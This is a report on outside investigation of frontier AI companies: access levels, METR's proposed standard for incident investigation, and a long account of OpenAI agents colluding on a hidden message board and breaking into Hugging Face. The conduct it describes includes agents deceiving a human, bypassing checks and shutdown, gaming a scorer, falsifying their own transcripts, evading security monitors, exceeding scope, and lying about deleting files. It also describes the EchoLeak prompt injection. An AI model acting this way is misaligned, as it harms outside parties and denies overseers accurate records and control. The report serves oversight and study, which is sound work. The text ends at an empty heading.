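# Independent investigation and audit of frontier AI companies: access, skills and staffing

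## What outside assessors do and what they need to see

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. Outside assessors are separate organisations that test, review, audit and investigate these companies' models and practices. The few that exist are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Until 2025 they mostly tested models shortly before release. Since then, some models have acted against their developers' intent while running inside those companies or in their tests, and assessors have begun to ask what happened and why.

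The developer holds nearly everything that could answer those questions: the records of what the model did, the training data, the software meant to catch the misbehaviour, and the employees who know how these fit together. It also has the most to lose from the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. US senator Josh Hawley, who was preparing an investigation, began by sending OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

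OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research look into the attack. A reader who commented under METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) praised the work but would not call it truly independent, because the authors' access to the next incident and their free use of OpenAI's models depended on OpenAI's goodwill. That is one commenter's opinion, but assessors do depend on developers. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access and computing credit from developers, and no assessor can work without access.

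### Agents, transcripts and training

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it act over many steps with little or no human input between them. The setup can be simple. In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how ARC ran the model in a loop. The model wrote code, a program ran the code and returned the result, and the model then wrote more code. It could also hand work to copies of itself.

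The record of one such run is a transcript. It contains the agent's instructions, its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers, and one of ARC's tests shows why an investigator would want it. The model needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated visitors out, and it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Someone who saw only the messages would find a false statement, perhaps the error of a model confused about what it is. With the chain of thought, the deception is hard to dispute. A "raw"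 chain of thought is one that nobody has summarised or filtered, and a summary could easily drop the one sentence that matters. (Even the raw text is imperfect evidence, since nothing guarantees that a model's written reasoning matches the process behind its actions.)

Agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers run monitors. Usually, another AI model checks the agents' reasoning and actions, and people review whatever it flags.

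The behaviour comes largely from training, which adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair a program and the scorer checks only whether the program's tests pass, an attempt that rewrites the tests scores as well as a real repair, and training makes both more likely. If an agent later tampers with a real system in the same way, that scorer may be the root cause, meaning the feature of training, instructions or environment without which the incident would not have happened.

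### Five questions an assessor can ask

Before a model is released, assessors test it to try to find out what it can do and what it is inclined to do, while there is still time to delay or change it. They bring their own tasks. ARC's included a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiding traces on the current one. Such testing continues, and METR's *Updates* show a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

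*What happened, and why?* METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, and what it did to avoid detection. Finding an incident's root cause is harder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. This would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, which METR expects could take weeks or months.

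To test whether a developer would notice a misbehaving AI agent, an assessor plays the agent and tries to get harmful actions past the developer's monitor. The assessor needs to work inside the developer's internal systems, because a monitor that watches employees' agents has no public version to test. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff members had spent three weeks on such a test at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities.

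To learn what a training run rewarded, an auditor goes through its data, tasks and scorers. This work overlaps with the search for a root cause, but it can begin before anything has gone wrong. Without those records, an investigator may establish that an agent cheated, and even that it cheats often, but still be unable to identify the scorer that led it to cheat.

*How large is the risk from everything the company runs?* This includes models the company has not released to the public. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the participants in METR's first assessment of this kind, and stresses that it covered what new models could get away with before outsiders know they exist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its facts into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt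 them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). It draws on METR's own model tests, information from the companies and a monitor test, so a company-wide assessment depends on the other kinds of work having been done well. A more modest version is to review a developer's own risk report, in which the developer argues, with evidence, how large the risks from its models are.

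Some of this work is very new. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) divided the organisation's work into capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment, with no workstream for incident investigation. By August 2026, METR was listing incident investigation among the projects that new donations would fund.

### What developers want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gives the fullest account from the developers' side in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes three functions an outside assessor can serve.

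Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The assessor can re-run the developer's tests, since a result may depend on the exact wording of a prompt or on a sampling setting. It can also ask whether the tests measure the right thing. A hacking exercise, for example, might measure real offensive skill or only the ability to solve puzzles. Or it can follow the argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe, checking whether the developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this last method is limited because documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may not match how it does work.

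Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods that the assessor chooses, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise that the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity. In this role, the assessor is more like a contractor than a check on the company.

All three start from an assessment that the developer has made or is about to make. None of them is an inquiry into an incident, and the Forum expressly leaves wider auditing practices aside. The Forum also treats outside work as something developers commission "where appropriate", choosing its depth and giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. Some of that caution is reasonable, since the Forum also finds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. But an assessor who sees only the minimum needed to check a claim will struggle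 to find problems the developer has made no claim about.

### Three kinds of access

How much an assessor can find depends on what it can see, and for years there was no common way to describe this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time.

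Assessors' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an assessor can send the model prompts and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. The assessor may also get versions of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. With grey-box access, the assessor can also see some of the model's internals and fine-tune it (train it further on the assessor's own data). White-box access gives the assessor full access to the model, including its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) and its gradients (which show how a change in each parameter would change the result).

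Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An assessor who can only sample outputs and who tries 1,000 times will miss it about nine times in ten. An assessor with grey-box access to log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, can calculate the chance of that answer without having to sample it.

Information about the model covers the training data, the settings and tools of the released product, the developer's internal test results, and the safeguards. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues combine all three into levels that they think match the Code's different standards of "appropriate" access.

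| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, versions without refusal training, safety filters switched off | System prompt, topics left out of training, brief statements about internal results, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities | Also detailed internal test methods and product settings | At least 20 business days |
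| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to safety filters | Also the make-up of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

ARC's test of GPT-4 shows what goes wrong when each of these is insufficient. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC had only early versions and could not fine-tune them. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which are relevant to the task. OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that the released GPT-4 could copy itself, but ARC's test could not have ruled it out.

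Suppose that ARC had received the final model but no information about it, and the model had declined to set up the server. The model might have lacked the skill, or a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation, might have stopped it. ARC could not tell which without reading the prompt. If the prompt was the cause, a user who found a way around that line would have a more dangerous model than ARC had reported. ARC also would not know whether the developer's own staff had got further with better tools. Developers sometimes address this only with an assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results.

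Too little time can also make test results wrong. Suppose a bug in the assessor's loop cuts off long commands, so every run stops at the same step. An assessor with a month reads the transcripts, fixes the bug and reruns the test, but one with only a few days reports the failures as evidence that the model cannot do the task. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK institute had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even the lowest level in the table requires more time than assessors of a major model received in 2025.

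More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An assessor with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents, and no amount of documentation will reveal a hidden behaviour that can be detected only in the model's activations.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture to a rival, a version without refusals could help a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, and every visitor takes up employees' time. The results of a long test may also not apply to the released model if it changes before release. Charnock and colleagues think that expiring accounts, on-site reading rooms and similar measures from other industries can contain most of the security risk, and they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today. That seems right, since developers have provided each of its main elements before.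 The case for AL3 is less settled because the supporting experiments used openly available models, and outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed one. The scheme also has a gap for anyone investigating an incident. It was designed for tests of dangerous capabilities and makes no provision for staff interviews or transcripts of the incident.

### From 2023 to the complaint of 2024

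The practice began with a small team at ARC under Beth Barnes. She explained its purpose in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, saying that someone should check whether systems are safe before companies build dangerous ones, and certainly before they connect them to the internet. In the first half of 2023 the team, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 ahead of release. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called the ability the team was looking for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The team became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. It stressed that it had not audited anyone and that its arrangements with developers were informal pilots.

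Many people in AI safety nevertheless assumed that METR routinely saw new models early. In 2024 a critic of the companies reviewed the public record and concluded that METR had apparently had no special access since those tests, and that developers hardly used external evaluators. The critic found one recent exception, a limited arrangement between Google DeepMind and the UK institute, and later added a second, in which Google gave outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off its safety filters. METR's own list of evaluations fits the complaint, with no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. One person familiar with METR's work with Anthropic recalled that keeping a model running for outsiders was a burden while the company was rebuilding its infrastructure, and that the contacts on both sides kept changing. The same person thought that access was easy to grant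 once the set-up existed, and proposed that if ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to. Access has since widened. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint US and UK government test of a model released in October 2024, and in 2026 METR's staff spent weeks testing internal monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

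## A proposed standard for investigating AI incidents

On 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigation or at least reviewing it closely. METR's questions cover what the agent did and how its training and deployment led it to do so.

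In a hypothetical incident, an employee of an AI developer asks an agent to free 500 gigabytes on a shared server before a large job starts at midnight. The agent's system prompt forbids it to delete other teams' files without permission. The agent clears 300 gigabytes of temporary files, then deletes another team's folder called "old_runs", which holds the only copy of two weeks of experimental results. It tells the employee that it removed only temporary files.

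### What the agent did

METR proposes that investigators first establish which models took part in an incident, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A transcript isn't enough to establish this, because it contains only what the agent received and did. If an engineer had switched off the monitor on that server a week earlier because of false alarms, the transcript wouldn't show it. Someone would have to ask the engineer, which is one reason METR wants investigators to interview staff. Written questions to the company are a poor substitute, because the company chooses who answers and the investigator may not know to ask about the monitor.

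METR also asks how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident and whether the agent took active steps to deceive people. Both questions require complete transcripts. Suppose that 200 steps before the deletion, the agent looked up who owned "old_runs" and noted that the team was still using the folder. If the developer hands over only the 20 steps around the deletion, which include the remark that the folder looks abandoned, the agent will seem to have made an honest mistake. An investigator who has also read the earlier steps will see the agent's final message to the employee as a lie.

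To find out whether several agents colluded, an investigator needs transcripts from runs other than the one under investigation. For example, another agent might have left a note on the server saying that a folder was safe to remove. Whoever chooses which transcripts are in scope therefore determines whether the investigator can find that note. For the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

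Even a developer searching its own records can leave out relevant ones. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

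METR's hardest question about the agent's conduct is whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigator can't answer this from records of the incident, which cover only the circumstances that occurred, and so has to run the model, reproduce the situation and change one thing at a time. In the case of the deleted folder, the investigator might let the other team answer messages, state outright that the folder has no backup, or give the agent the ability to edit the deletion log. The investigator would then count how often the agent deletes the folder or alters the log in 100 runs.

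Such reruns also help to distinguish a mistake from misalignment, in which the agent knowingly violates the user's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers gave the model a small coding task in which an automatic check refused to save its work because of errors already in the code. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors.

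If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when the researchers described the situation as someone else's, but it never did. It cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it chose the narrow review no more often after cheating than after honest work. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but conceded that the model might have recognised the test.

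The Claude incidents are better evidence for METR's request, because Anthropic drew a conclusion from the transcripts and revised it after running the models. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

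Its staff later restarted the model from points within the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards excuses for continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed.

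In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real. The transcript alone is reassuring, but in most of Anthropic's reruns the model kept attacking. An investigator with every transcript but no access to the models could easily have judged both too favourably.

### Why training produced it

METR wants investigators to run prompt-based classifiers over the training data to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour. Each classifier is a language model that answers the same written question about every training transcript. For the deleted folder, the question might be "Did the agent destroy something it had been told to leave alone and then misreport it?"

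Suppose the answer is yes for 3% of attempts at one set of storage tasks, where the scorer checked only how much space was free, and for almost no attempts at other tasks. The developer's own description of its training would probably not mention this, because its staff may not have noticed. A random sample of the transcripts would probably miss these cases too if storage tasks were only a small part of training.

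A high count doesn't prove that the storage tasks caused the behaviour, since the model may have learned it elsewhere and had more opportunities to show it in those tasks. An ablation can test this by retraining the model without the storage tasks and checking whether it still deletes the folder. METR lists ablations as helpful for more thorough investigations, not as part of basic access, presumably because retraining a frontier model is expensive.

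METR also asks whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. An investigator would need training transcripts in date order, or saved versions of the model from different stages of training, because an investigator cannot tell this from the finished model.

Anthropic has tried some of this on its own models. Its staff found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't rise during training, which suggested that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training reduced the behaviour on a separate test, but Anthropic found no definitive root cause. Outsiders may do no better with the same records, so an investigation under METR's proposal may not find the cause even with full access. METR is now investigating all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents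 and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

METR's last question is whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause. Suppose the developer removes the agent's permission to delete other teams' folders. That would be enough if the agent had misread who owned the folder, but if training had taught it to meet targets and misreport how it met them, it would keep doing so wherever it still had permission. The investigator has to learn from staff what the developer plans to change, then run the model with that change in situations the developer didn't consider.

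### Causes and the records that reveal them

A year before METR's proposal, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) drew on the study of human error to address the same problem. Aviation investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from a pilot's slip to the airline's practices. Ezell and colleagues do the same for AI agents, sorting the causes into three groups.

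System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its user and tools. Contextual factors vary between uses, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term refers only to visible flaws in behaviour and does not assume that models think as people do.

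The deleted folder could have causes in all three groups:

| Group | Possible causes | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The scaffolding cut the owner's name from the file listing; a recent update added storage tasks with a poor scorer | Logs of each scaffolding component, system prompt, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The agent could not free 500 gigabytes without breaking the rule; it had deletion rights it did not need; the folder's name was misleading | User's request, information the agent received, tool permissions, state of the server before and after |
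| Cognitive errors | The agent overlooked the owner's name, took "old" to mean abandoned, or put the user's target above the system prompt | Chain of thought, responses and actions |

Investigators can easily overlook scaffolding logs. If the server returned the owner's name but the scaffolding dropped it, the agent never received the name, and investigators could discover this only from a log of the scaffolding's inputs and outputs.

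Ezell and colleagues also tried their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private data. Ezell's team could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed and that the email had reached the model. They would have needed the model's reasoning to tell whether it had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

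Because such records are often sensitive, Ezell and colleagues propose putting only some of them in an incident report: the exact version of the model, settings such as the random seed, basic facts about the tools, and redacted logs. The developer should keep the complete logs and change logs and give them to investigators on request.

Investigators can examine the logs of an incident only if the developer still has them. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both it and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. The fourth Claude incident took place in January and came to light in August. It occurred in Anthropic's own testing, but a similar incident at a customer could have left no logs to examine. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, rerunning an incident also requires a snapshot of the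 file system as the agent found it, so even complete logs may not be enough. If the agent used live websites, an exact rerun may be impossible.

### Where the two approaches differ

Ezell and colleagues' framework differs most from METR's approach in how it treats motive. Ezell and colleagues would classify the deletion as an error of decision-making whether the agent put the user's target above the system prompt or misunderstood what the developer wanted. Investigators could note that the agent knew the rule and lied about breaking it, but no part of the framework depends on this. It is central for METR, because an agent that knowingly breaks a rule and hides it may do the same with something more important than a folder. The framework also has no equivalent of METR's questions about collusion and about how far the agent would have gone.

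Ezell and colleagues also differ from METR on training data. The documents they want would show an investigator that the developer had added storage tasks in its last update. METR's classifiers could show how often the agent had lied in those tasks without being penalized.

On the other hand, Ezell and colleagues' approach is better at catching ordinary faults. If the scaffolding had dropped the owner's name, a search of the training data might take weeks and find nothing. Ordinary explanations like this are common. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, but stopped doing so once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. It therefore makes sense to check the logs, tools and instructions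 before asking METR's harder questions. A faulty tool doesn't rule out a bad motive, though, and in the invented case the agent's false report would still need explaining.

### Quick first reports

A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower initial investigations that would give the public and others the basic facts sooner, The Decoder reports. In the invented case, a report after a few days could name the model, describe the deletion and the false message, and disclose that the monitor was off. Other companies using the same model could then check their agents' permissions without waiting for anyone to search the training data.

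Anthropic's July disclosure shows both the benefit and the risk of such speed. Anthropic told the public about three real break-ins within weeks of the discovery of the last one, but it also offered an explanation that it later withdrew. It says it made this mistake partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. A quick report on the deleted folder should therefore state what the agent did and leave open whether it knew that it was breaking the rule.

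## The outside investigation of the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face

METR got the chance to try its proposal one day after making it. On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and their investigators started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. They published their report four weeks later.

### The attack

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't allow a break-in, which the test's developers couldn't always tell in advance. They estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the given vulnerability.

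From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents from communicating. But the sandboxes shared an internal server from which agents could install software packages. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that it could leave short messages on this server, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. Greenblatt and his two co-investigators found that by 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

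The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted the right answer to every task and earned a perfect score. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

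Some of the agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By then the attack accounted for around 60% of the traffic on the message board. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but most had already stopped. A large group, including all the agents the investigators identified as coordinating the attack, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know.

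### Six days at OpenAI

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, and each visit changed the report considerably.

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received the full board, which had some 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

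Two days later, they sent OpenAI a detailed list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to go ahead without it if the report could say clearly what was missing. OpenAI preferred this, saying it would need much more time to assemble everything. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask questions and continue their analysis.

In the second draft, the investigators complained more specifically that most of the agents involved in the attack seemed to be missing from the transcripts they had. They had traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and found that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen this time by a simple search for every ExploitGym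 agent whose transcript mentioned the message board. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought, and estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

This was much better than what OpenAI had first offered. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, one of their most important findings. A two-day investigation would have missed it. OpenAI deserves some credit, since its staff confirmed that the company's selection of transcripts was inadequate and then acted on it.

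The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the incident and how the datasets were created. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on staff to find and hand over what they requested.

As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free credits for running the developer's models. The investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth in six days, mostly on AI agents that read the transcripts. OpenAI also helped in ways that no outsider could have arranged. It raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), and it turned off safety filters that had hindered the analysis by making the models refuse to discuss hacking.

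### Seven questions and their answers

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. The first six resemble questions from METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators call their answers preliminary.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its cyber filters (about 5%) |
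| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, which told them to use only one specified vulnerability; later, requests from other agents |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Set up the message board on 8 July, found credentials on 10 July, entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July |
| How did they reason, and how did this change? | Most hoped to learn about the scorer; many recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway |
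| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from the scorer and from automated security checks, rarely from people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale, with coordinators, assignments and vetoes |
| Did the nature of the test contribute? | Yes, especially the impossible tasks |

The agents seem to have gone to Hugging Face mainly for the scorer more often than for the answers. One of the investigators has said that, before the investigation, she assumed they had gone to steal the answers. The team had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of 11 July and label the reasons in their chains of thought. Of the 100 agents, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or getting access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was labelled the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or records for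 about 30%.

These numbers are weak evidence on their own because most agents gave both reasons, the two are hard to tell apart, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The sequence of events is more convincing. The agents could work out any flag within hours of setting up the board, so a stolen answer would have added little, yet they carried on for days. They thought they lacked a way to make a cheat look legitimate, and for that they needed to know how the scorer worked.

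The agents' reasoning also makes it hard to explain the attack as a misunderstanding. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

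One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, but dropped the plan after a third agent vetoed it as social engineering. The third agent appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The team searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

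Many agents also worked for the group to their own disadvantage. For instance, the group could learn what the scorer did after a submission only if an agent submitted its answer and ended its own run. Coordinating agents recruited others that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, and sometimes pressed them hard to submit. The investigators think even a very long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have achieved some of these results alone. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have underestimated what these models could do.

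Agents tried to get past automated security checks at both companies and put a lot of work into altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators can't rule out that they missed better ones.

An agent given an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat. Because the tasks involved flaws in existing software, agents often tried to download other versions of it, which led them to the package server and, through it, to each other. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them enough budget to run for days.

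But this is the only one of the seven questions that is directly about a cause, and it is about the test. None is about the models' training. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took on assignments from strangers. The investigators couldn't pursue this promising lead because training was out of scope.

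### What was closed to them

The investigators could read the transcripts of the model behind 95% of the activity, but they couldn't run it. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out reruns like those that led Anthropic to change its mind about Claude Mythos 5. Keeping a copy on an isolated machine might have allowed reruns at little risk.

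The agreement excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's own summary both give the start as 7 July, and virtually all the data is from that date or later.) OpenAI said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out important events before and after it.

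In August, OpenAI said at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. It also said that agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. By 19 July, they had administrator rights on the cluster of machines that ran the package server. This is probably a more worrying sign about OpenAI's ability to control its own models than the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators weren't allowed to look into it.

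The investigators' evidence also had a gap within the period. On 4 July, agents overloaded the package server with traffic and it went down, which prompted a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the switch erased all the messages on the old server. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, in which an agent came across a message board that other agents were already using. For the rest of the time before the switch, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

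The report traces in detail how the July board grew from its first message, but it can't explain why these models were so ready to create one. The agents of 8 July started with an empty server, and at least two of them found ways to use it for messages within hours of each other, so whatever inclined them to do this was in place before the test began.

Two days after the security investigation began, OpenAI started tens of thousands more agents, although agents had just gained administrator access to a shared server and brought it down. None of the seven questions covers what OpenAI's staff knew or whether they acted sensibly, though they may have had good reason to think they had fixed the problem. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies, the extent of the breach, or whether the agents had used the same board to attack companies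 other than Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's own report

On most of these matters, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which was released on the same day as the outside report. Fortune counted 37 pages in OpenAI's report and 91 in the outside one. According to OpenAI's report, the company reconstructed what the agents did, examined why its safeguards had failed and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

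Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The agents had also got into systems belonging to other outside parties. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour to more than two months before the attack and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

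These admissions make OpenAI's report more believable, but METR and Redwood can't vouch for any of it, because they hadn't seen it before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope. Agreement between the two reports is also weak evidence that they are accurate, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when writing its own. CrowdStrike checked some of the findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI.

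The company's report also gives readers little they can check for themselves. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, criticizes the report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and for treating the problem as mostly an ordinary engineering matter. Readers who want to see what the agents wrote as they decided to join the attack have to rely on the outside report, and OpenAI had a say in how much of that reasoning the outside report could include.

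### OpenAI's control over the text

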